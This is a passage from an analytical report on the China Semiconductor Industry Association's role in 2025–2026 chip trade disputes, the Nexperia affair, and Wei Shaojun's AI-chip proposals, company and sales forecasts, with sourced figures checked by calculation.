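CSIA was interpreting existing customs rules and had no power to make law. It only recommended that importers declare the fab's location. The regulations leave the detailed criteria to the General Administration of Customs, working with the Ministry of Commerce. Geopolitechs' *The Impact of the Tariff War on China's Semiconductor Market* explains that China was keeping the standard it had used before the trade war, although Chen's headline described the notice as a change to the rules.

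The notice still surprised the market. Investors had generally assumed that the place of packaging decided a chip's origin, Bernstein analysts said in InnovationAus' *US outsourced chipmakers will escape China's tariffs*. Moving packaging to another country is much easier than moving a fab.

For example, if an American company designs a chip, a fab in Taiwan makes it and a plant in Malaysia packages it, the chip's origin is Taiwan, and the Chinese importer pays none of the 125 percent tariff. If a fab in Texas makes a $1.00 chip and the same Malaysian plant packages it, the chip's origin is the United States. The importer then owes a tariff of $1.25, which brings the cost to $2.25 before other taxes.

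The rule therefore favoured American companies that used Asian fabs over those that manufactured in the United States. InnovationAus reported the share movements below. The estimates of US production come from TrendForce's *China's New Chip-Origin Rules Put Foundries and IDMs on Edge* (2025), which cites the Chinese trade site ijiwei.

| Company | Wafer production | Share price after the notice |
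|---|---|---|
| AMD | Outsourced, largely to TSMC | Up 6% |
| Nvidia | Outsourced, largely to TSMC | Up 2.6% |
| Qualcomm | Outsourced, including to TSMC | Up 1.1% |
| Texas Instruments | About 90% in its own fabs, mostly in the US | Down more than 8% |
| Intel | 20–30% at US sites | Down more than 6% |
| Analog Devices | 30–40% at its US sites | Down 3.3% |

Outsourcing did not guarantee an exemption. TSMC had reportedly begun mass production of 4 nm chips in Arizona in late 2024, and a chip made there would count as American no matter who designed it.

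Investors also expected Chinese foundries to gain. Chen reported that SMIC's shares rose 5.9 percent in Hong Kong and that shares of Hua Hong, the second-largest Chinese foundry, rose 14 percent. Chinese manufacturers that relied on American-made chips faced higher costs. Trivium China predicted in *China says 125% tariff will hit US-origin chips* that these imports would stop almost overnight, disrupting Chinese supply chains.

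Before the end of April, import agents reported that Chinese customs was exempting several categories of American chips, though not memory, from the retaliatory tariff. In mid-May, after talks in Geneva, China cut the tariff to 10 percent, which reduced the charge on the Texas chip from $1.25 to 10 cents. China kept the 10 percent rate under the truce that Trump and Xi Jinping reached that autumn. There is no evidence that CSIA influenced these government decisions.

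### Trade investigations in Washington and Beijing

CSIA was less visible when Washington acted on trade in 2025. On 13 January, the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, with unrestricted access for 18 allies and partners. *US export control on AI tech draws criticism* (Fan, 2025) quoted China's commerce and foreign ministries, Chinese experts and SIA, but not CSIA. No CSIA statement on the rule is known.

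The US inquiry into China's older-generation chips affected CSIA's members more directly. The US Trade Representative opened it on 23 December 2024 to examine whether China was unfairly trying to dominate the industry. The *SIA Statement on Biden Administration's Launch of Section 301 Trade Investigation* (2024), issued the same day, described that month's Chinese calls to limit purchases of American chips as "particularly troubling".

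Other Chinese bodies led the opposition to the inquiry. The China Council for the Promotion of International Trade objected within days on behalf of Chinese business, according to Global Times' *CCPIT firmly opposes US 301 investigation against China's semiconductor industry* (2024). CAAM and the machinery chamber sent witnesses to the March hearing. CSIA did not, though it may have been among the 26 parties that filed written comments.

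Despite the opposition, the US Trade Representative issued an adverse finding in December 2025. According to Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026), the new tariff starts at zero and will rise on 23 June 2027 to a rate still to be announced. It adds to an existing 50 percent tariff on Chinese chips.

In September 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analog chips and a separate inquiry into US measures that it considered discriminatory. CSIA backed both while also calling for cooperation and competition on market principles, according to Ma (2025) in *US chip companies such as Broadcom allegedly dumping in China*.

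The Jiangsu Semiconductor Industry Association, a provincial body, filed the complaint behind the anti-dumping case. It named Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Broadcom and ON Semiconductor, and alleged dumping margins above 300 percent. At a 300 percent margin, a chip with a normal value of $400 sells in China for $100. The association put the American products' average share of the Chinese market at 41 percent, and said imports had grown from 1.159 billion units in 2022 to 1.59 billion in 2024.

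These figures seem to conflict with CSIA's warning in December 2024 that American supply was unstable, since the Jiangsu association was now complaining that too many cheap American chips were arriving. Both could be true of different products. But the case covered only two kinds of analog chip, made at 40 nm or above, according to MLex's *China's Mofcom launches anti-dumping probe into certain US analog IC chips* (2025). Chinese companies could hope to replace American suppliers in these older products.

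The ministry expected to finish its investigation by 13 September 2026. In November 2025 the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of the truce. It is unclear how the ministry formally resolved the case.

### The Nexperia dispute

CSIA's next major protest concerned the Netherlands. Nexperia, a former Philips business based in Nijmegen, makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. Wingtech, a Chinese company and CSIA member, bought it in 2018.

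At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act, a rarely used law that allowed it to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions while production continued. For a year, Nexperia would need permission to transfer assets, dismiss executives or make other major decisions (Liang and Hu, 2025, *Dutch Intervention in Nexperia Sparks Questions over U.S. Influence*). An Amsterdam court also removed Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and appointed a non-Chinese interim replacement.

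The Dutch government cited "serious governance shortcomings", according to Seed Daily. MERICS describes a concern that Nexperia was moving operations and intellectual property to China.

US controls were also part of the background. The Commerce Department had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. In late September 2025 it extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which covered Nexperia after a 60-day grace period. Liang and Hu, writing in a Chinese state newspaper, suspected American influence over the Dutch decision. The timing makes their suspicion understandable but does not prove it.

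CSIA responded on 14 October, two days after the Dutch government made its order public. It promised firm support for its members and opposed "selective and discriminatory restrictions" on Chinese companies' overseas branches, according to The Star's *China Focus* (2025). It also accused the Dutch of abusing the idea of national security. The court's choice of a non-Chinese replacement gave some support to the charge of discrimination. However, press reports of CSIA's statement quote no answer to the allegations about how Nexperia was run.

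CGTN (2025) reported that the Ministry of Commerce criticised the Dutch intervention two days after CSIA did. But the ministry had already barred Nexperia's Chinese operation and its subcontractors from exporting certain products, in an order dated 4 October, according to Nexperia. The sequence of the statements therefore does not show that the association was leading.

This ban had a much larger effect than any statement. Duan reported for the Taiwanese news site cnyes that about 70 percent of the chips Nexperia made in the Netherlands went to China for packaging, and that carmakers from Germany to Japan felt the disruption. The Chinese government was now interrupting a global supply chain, although CSIA had earlier called for such chains to be kept stable.

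On 1 November the ministry said it would exempt exports that met its criteria, DW reported. The Dutch government suspended its order later that month, but the court's measures stayed in force. On 28 November Wingtech was still demanding its control back. At the end of January 2026 Wei Shaojun, a CSIA vice-chairman, warned that the Dutch curbs could break Europe's chip supply chain, according to Digitimes.

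### The US measures of 2026

In April 2026, the Commerce Department ordered American toolmakers to stop selling equipment to several plants belonging to Hua Hong, a leading Chinese foundry, and its subsidiary Huali (FDD, *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers*, 2026). Members of Congress were also promoting the MATCH Act, a bill to bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment closer to American ones. Liang and Hu criticised the bill in the state press in *China's Chip Boom Defies Export Restrictions* (2026). The bill revived the issue of allied controls, which had prompted CSIA's "stern statement" of February 2023.

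No CSIA statement is known on the Hua Hong order, the bill, or the US move to close what the Commerce Department called loopholes in its chip controls. China responded publicly to that move on 4 June, when Ministry of Commerce spokesperson He Yongqian said the United States had repeatedly abused export controls and urged it to correct its "wrong practices", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). Xinhua's report does not mention CSIA.

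The lack of any prominent CSIA protest over Hua Hong is striking, because the association had quickly defended Wingtech and losing equipment supplies threatens a foundry's ability to expand and maintain its fabs. CSIA may have commented on its website or WeChat account without attracting wider coverage. It did speak on another issue that year, when Wei advised caution over buying Nvidia's H200 chips.

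## The drive for Chinese AI chips, 2025 and 2026

Wei Shaojun, the Tsinghua University professor who heads CSIA's IC Design Branch, speaks for the association on AI chips more often than anyone else. In 2025 he urged China to stop building AI on Nvidia's kind of chip, and in July 2026 he launched a competing product. He made his case in speeches and interviews, not in formal CSIA statements, so it is often unclear whether he was speaking for the association, for himself or for his company.

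### The case against Nvidia

At a forum in Singapore in September 2025, Wei called on China and other Asian countries to stop using Nvidia's GPUs for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top China silicon figure calls on country to stop using Nvidia GPUs*, which drew on a Bloomberg report. He argued that Asian developers were copying the American method of training large language models on Nvidia or AMD GPUs, and warned that this limited their independence and could become "lethal". He pointed to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as evidence that better algorithms could make up for some of the missing hardware. He also argued that GPUs were first designed for graphics and that China should develop a processor specifically for training language models, but he gave no design for one.

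The point about graphics is weak, because Nvidia's latest data-centre GPUs have almost nothing to do with graphics. The argument about dependence is much stronger after the American bans on ZTE and Huawei.

Leaving Nvidia would still be expensive because so much software depends on CUDA, the platform Nvidia introduced in 2006 for programming its GPUs. The main tools for building AI models were developed around it, so a developer who changes chips may have to rewrite and retest a lot of code. Wei accepts this. In a speech that November, he described China as tied to Nvidia through its models, chip designs and software, which he saw as a reason to leave soon.

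Manufacturing is the harder problem, because a special-purpose chip still needs an advanced fab, and in China that meant relying almost entirely on SMIC. Wei acknowledged in Singapore that China's chip industry was years behind those of the United States and Taiwan. Google trains its own large models on special-purpose chips, so Tom's Hardware goes too far when it says they have yet to gain traction in AI.

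The Chinese government was already discouraging some purchases. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports that China's internet regulator told Alibaba and other companies that same month to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can also run AI. Wei cited Beijing's opposition to another Nvidia chip, the H20, so he was at least partly defending an existing policy.

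### Support for the H200

In December 2025 the US government allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. The next month Wei was cautious about the H200 but also welcomed it. According to Asia Times, he told Global Times that "the rational flow of high-end computing resources" helped AI develop and that "technology has no borders". He also said that imports could ease short-term demand without weakening China's resolve to innovate independently, according to Longport. In *Semiconductor industry veteran supports H200 chip imports* (2026), Trivium China interpreted the interview as support for the imports and as a guide to Beijing's attitude.

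The two positions are compatible if imports are a stopgap. Chinese companies needed computing power at once, and no domestic chip could supply enough of it. But every H200 gives developers another reason to write software for CUDA, which is the dependence Wei had warned about. About six weeks earlier, he had called on China to "decisively abandon" the American technological route. He did not explain how companies would buy Nvidia's chips in large numbers while preparing to abandon that route.

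TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 28 January 2026 that Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Nvidia had planned a first shipment of only 40,000 to 80,000. Wei may have influenced the decision, since Trivium China considers him highly influential with policymakers. He may equally have known what the government was likely to decide and prepared the public for it.

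### Putting memory on top of logic

Wei set out his alternative to Nvidia on 25 November 2025, in a speech translated in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert: domestic 14 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM*. He proposed joining a 14 nm logic chip, which does the calculations, to an 18 nm memory chip, which holds the data. Chinese fabs could already make both kinds of chip. He said the combination could match Nvidia's 4 nm chips.

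The idea is to reduce the time and energy used to move data. An AI processor must constantly fetch numbers from memory, and this can take more of both than the arithmetic does. Nvidia places stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. Wei would put the memory directly on top of the logic and join the two with hybrid bonding, which presses tiny copper contacts together without solder. The contacts sit less than a hundredth of a millimetre apart, so there is room for a great many, and the data travels a very short distance.

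The other half of the proposal is a "software-defined" chip, which uses software to rearrange its circuits for different tasks. Wei and his colleagues at Tsinghua began working on such circuits in 2006. A chip built for one type of model can become outdated when the models change, which Wei says now happens every two or three months. A reconfigurable chip should be easier to adapt than a specialized chip and more efficient than a general-purpose GPU.

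TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM* cites a Chinese report in which Wei said the design performs 120 trillion operations a second, at 2 trillion per watt. Those figures imply a power draw of about 60 watts. He reportedly said they beat those of Nvidia's A100, an older 7 nm chip. The table compares them with Nvidia's published maximum figures for its server chips.

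| Chip | Process node | Operations per second | Power | Operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei's design | 14 nm logic, 18 nm memory | 120 trillion, precision not stated | About 60 W (implied) | 2 trillion |
| Nvidia A100 | 7 nm | 312 trillion at 16-bit precision | 400 W | 0.78 trillion |
| Nvidia H100 | 4 nm | 989 trillion at 16-bit precision | 700 W | 1.41 trillion |

Wei's design reaches 38 percent of the A100's speed and 12 percent of the H100's, but it is about 2.6 times as efficient as the A100 and 1.4 times as efficient as the H100. Eight of Wei's chips would nearly match an H100's speed and draw about 480 watts, though linking them would add some delay and use some extra power. The claim to rival Nvidia's 4 nm chips therefore makes sense for efficiency but not for the speed of a single chip.

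Even the efficiency result depends on the precision of the arithmetic, which Wei did not give. Chips work faster when they use fewer digits for each number. The A100 performs only 19.5 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so 120 trillion would be remarkable at that precision but poor at 8-bit. Wei also gave no benchmark, such as the time needed to train a known model, so there is no way to tell how much of its theoretical speed the chip would reach in use.

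His largest claim is also hard to reproduce. He said that a computing centre performing 10²¹ operations a second would use 85 percent less energy with his chips than with "traditional architectures", at 57 percent of the cost. At 2 trillion operations a second per watt, his chips would draw 500 megawatts. That is 61 percent less than the roughly 1,280 megawatts A100s would draw, and 29 percent less than the roughly 710 megawatts for H100s. Wei may have assumed that ordinary chips spend far more time idle while waiting for data, which would raise the saving, but he did not say so.

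### Wei's own chip company

Wei had a commercial interest in this design. In early July 2026 he formally unveiled a Shanghai start-up, Dongfang Suanxin, to sell AI chips of this kind. Investors had valued it at 12.2 billion yuan ($1.8 billion) two years after its founding, according to Digitimes' *Tsinghua chip veteran's US$1.8bn 3D AI chip startup targets China's GPU gap* (2026). The company therefore already existed when he told Asia to give up Nvidia. His welcome for the H200 is more persuasive because it did not obviously help his business.

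The company launched its first chip, the DF1000, on 13 July. The 14 nm chip performs 520 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, about 53 percent of the H100's figure, according to EMSNow's *China's Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip*. Stacking should help most with moving data to and from memory, which the chip can do at 6.4 terabytes a second, about a third faster than the H200. The figures are the company's own, and neither EMSNow nor China Electronics News gives the chip's power draw, so the efficiency claim from November remains untested.

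Dongfang Suanxin planned to ship the DF1000 by the end of 2026 and to launch a successor with twice the speed in the fourth quarter. The successor would outperform the H200 on paper, but Nvidia has since moved on to faster generations of chips.

Wei acknowledged the limits of stacking in an interview with China Electronics News. Stacking lowers the yield, the share of finished chips that work, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If 90 percent of the chips in each layer work, about 81 percent of two-layer stacks and 66 percent of four-layer stacks will work. He also said that advanced manufacturing was still fundamental and that better fabs would improve his design too. On this account, stacking gives China more time but does not make the American equipment controls harmless.

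Wei's roles are difficult to separate. Electronics For You's *AI Chip Targets High-End Accelerators* identifies him as both the company's founder and CSIA's vice-chairman when it quotes his call for "a path of our own". The state also has a stake in the company through the National AI Industry Investment Fund. China Electronics News, which interviewed him, is close to the association. Its office is in the building of CCID, the ministry's research institute, and its masthead lists Zhang Li as president, evidently the same Zhang Li who runs CCID and CSIA's secretariat.

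No public record links CSIA's Packaging and Testing Branch to Wei's design or to a policy on AI chips. The branch seems to have its usual role of bringing packaging companies together. Advanced packaging has become one of the main ways to get more from older process nodes, and at the 2026 ICCAD conference Wei named it among the methods the industry should explore. But the DF1000 joins whole wafers before they are cut into chips, which is closer to a fab's work than to ordinary packaging.

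### What the sales figures count

Wei reports the design sector's sales each year at ICCAD. On 19 November 2026, press reports from the Beijing conference put his forecast for the year at 1,582.53 billion yuan, up 89.4 percent. Beijing Daily's *Domestic Chip Sales Expected to Exceed 1.58 Trillion Yuan This Year* (2026) and the financial site JRJ (2026) described this figure as the sales of China's chip industry.

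The figure of 1,582.53 billion yuan almost certainly covers chip design alone. A year earlier Wei had forecast design sales of 835.73 billion yuan for 2025, according to cnyes (2025), and 1,582.53 billion is 89.4 percent higher. The whole industry's total for 2025 was already 1,733.1 billion yuan, so 1,582.53 billion would have been a fall if it covered the whole industry.

The growth rate was calculated from an outdated figure for 2025 sales. By June 2026, Wei had revised 2025 design sales to 826.11 billion yuan, up 24.8 percent from 2024, Yicai reported. The 2026 forecast implies growth of 91.6 percent from the revised figure. The revision was small, but the 2026 forecast may need a larger one if prices move sharply at the end of the year.

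The forecast is surprising even compared with the sector's own expectations. In November 2025 Wei thought design sales might reach 1 trillion yuan by 2030. In July 2026 the sector was only nearing that mark, according to Levi Li's *China's IC design boom nears CNY1 trillion* (2026). Four months later the forecast for 2026 was more than 50% above that mark.

Wei counted roughly 3,900 design firms in June, most of them very small. In November he counted 4,324 and expected 947 of them to sell more than 100 million yuan of chips in 2026, up from a forecast of 831 for 2025. The number of these larger firms rose by 14 percent while total sales nearly doubled, so the growth must have come mostly from higher sales per company. Higher prices are one likely cause.

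CSIA's total for the whole industry overstates what the industry earns from its customers, because it adds together the revenue of design companies, fabs and packaging plants. Suppose a fabless company sells a chip for 100 yuan after paying a Chinese fab 40 yuan and a Chinese packaging plant 10. The total then includes 150 yuan for that chip, since the 50 yuan paid to the suppliers is counted once as their revenue and again in the price of the chip. The total is still useful for following activity over time.

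The latest annual sales total is 1,733.1 billion yuan for 2025, up 20.2 percent. Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) attributes the figure only to "industry statistics", but it very probably comes from CSIA. Design sales make up about 48 percent of the total.

### How much of the growth is memory prices?

AI data centres need huge amounts of memory, and memory prices soared in 2026. TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) forecast that worldwide memory sales would rise 248 percent that year, with much of the revenue coming from higher prices.

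In January and February 2026, the value of China's chip exports rose 72.6 percent, but the volume rose only 13 percent and the average price rose 52 percent, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). From January to July, chip exports roughly doubled to $216 billion. Xinhua's *China's Integrated Circuit Industry Grows Fast in the AI Era* (2026) reported that memory made up 70.1 percent of semiconductor exports and had grown by 221.7 percent. If these figures cover roughly the same goods, memory accounts for nearly all the growth in exports.

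Exports are an imperfect measure of design sales, partly because Samsung and SK Hynix also make memory in China. It is also unclear how the IC Design Branch treats companies such as YMTC and CXMT, which both design and manufacture memory. China had almost no technology of its own in the two main types of memory before these firms started in 2016, according to China Electronics News. CXMT has since shown its products at IC China, CSIA's trade fair.

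Smaller Chinese storage companies gained. One of them, DapuStor, increased its revenue by 341 percent in the first quarter of 2026, China Electronics News reported. Some memory companies expected their half-year profits to rise more than 600-fold, according to Global Times' *China's memory chip companies post surging half-year earnings growth* (2026).

The industry ministry's separate series shows much slower growth. The ministry put chip design revenue in the first half of 2026 at 236.5 billion yuan, up 20.1 percent, according to National Business Daily (2026). Doubled to cover a full year, that figure is less than a third of Wei's forecast. The ministry counts this revenue under information technology services, so the series probably leaves out many companies that the ministry classes as manufacturers.

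If design sales had grown by 20 to 25 percent, as they did in 2025 and in the ministry's series, they would have reached about 1 trillion yuan in 2026. The forecast is 550 to 590 billion yuan higher. Memory prices probably account for much of this gap, but sales of Chinese AI chips and the inclusion of more companies in the count may also contribute. Wei credited the growth to AI demand, which is compatible with a large effect from prices because AI demand also drove up the price of memory.

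### Warnings, engineers and the new five-year plan

In June 2026, before Wei announced his forecast, CSIA warned that the AI boom was distorting demand, straining production capacity, pushing up memory prices and overheating investment, according to Levi Li's *AI super cycle lifts semiconductors* (2026). Many CSIA members were profiting from the higher memory prices, so the warning went against their short-term interests. Wei made a similar but milder point at ICCAD, telling the industry not to chase growth alone while it still lacked basic technology and software, 199IT (2026) reported.

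Experienced engineers are also scarce. Earlier white papers on chip talent, which CSIA helped to compile, warned of a general shortage of workers. In June 2026, however, Wei said China had roughly enough junior and mid-level staff but too few senior engineers, and he asked for better talent policies. The large number of tiny firms probably makes this shortage worse by dividing the experienced engineers among them.

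On 15 September 2026 MIIT and the state planning agency released a plan for electronics manufacturing from 2026 to 2030. Its first task for strengthening the industry's foundations is to achieve breakthroughs in every part of the chip business, from design software and materials to packaging, for both older and leading-edge process nodes. The plan also supports AI clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips and gives priority to in-memory computing, a family of designs closely related to Wei's chip.

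This overlap is the best evidence that CSIA shaped the plan, but it is weak. Many research groups work on in-memory computing, and the plan lists it beside quantum and space-based computing. A state fund had also invested in Wei's company before the plan appeared, so officials could have learned about the technology that way. CSIA had access to the ministry through Zhang Li's two posts. But Global Times quotes outside analysts and a state telecoms researcher on the plan, and mentions no contribution from CSIA.

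Wei's role in spreading the policy is clearer. Sina reported that he lectured on AI and semiconductors in late November at a training course for the five-year plan's strategic industries. Changjiang Industry Group, a state-owned investor in Hubei province, hosted the course.
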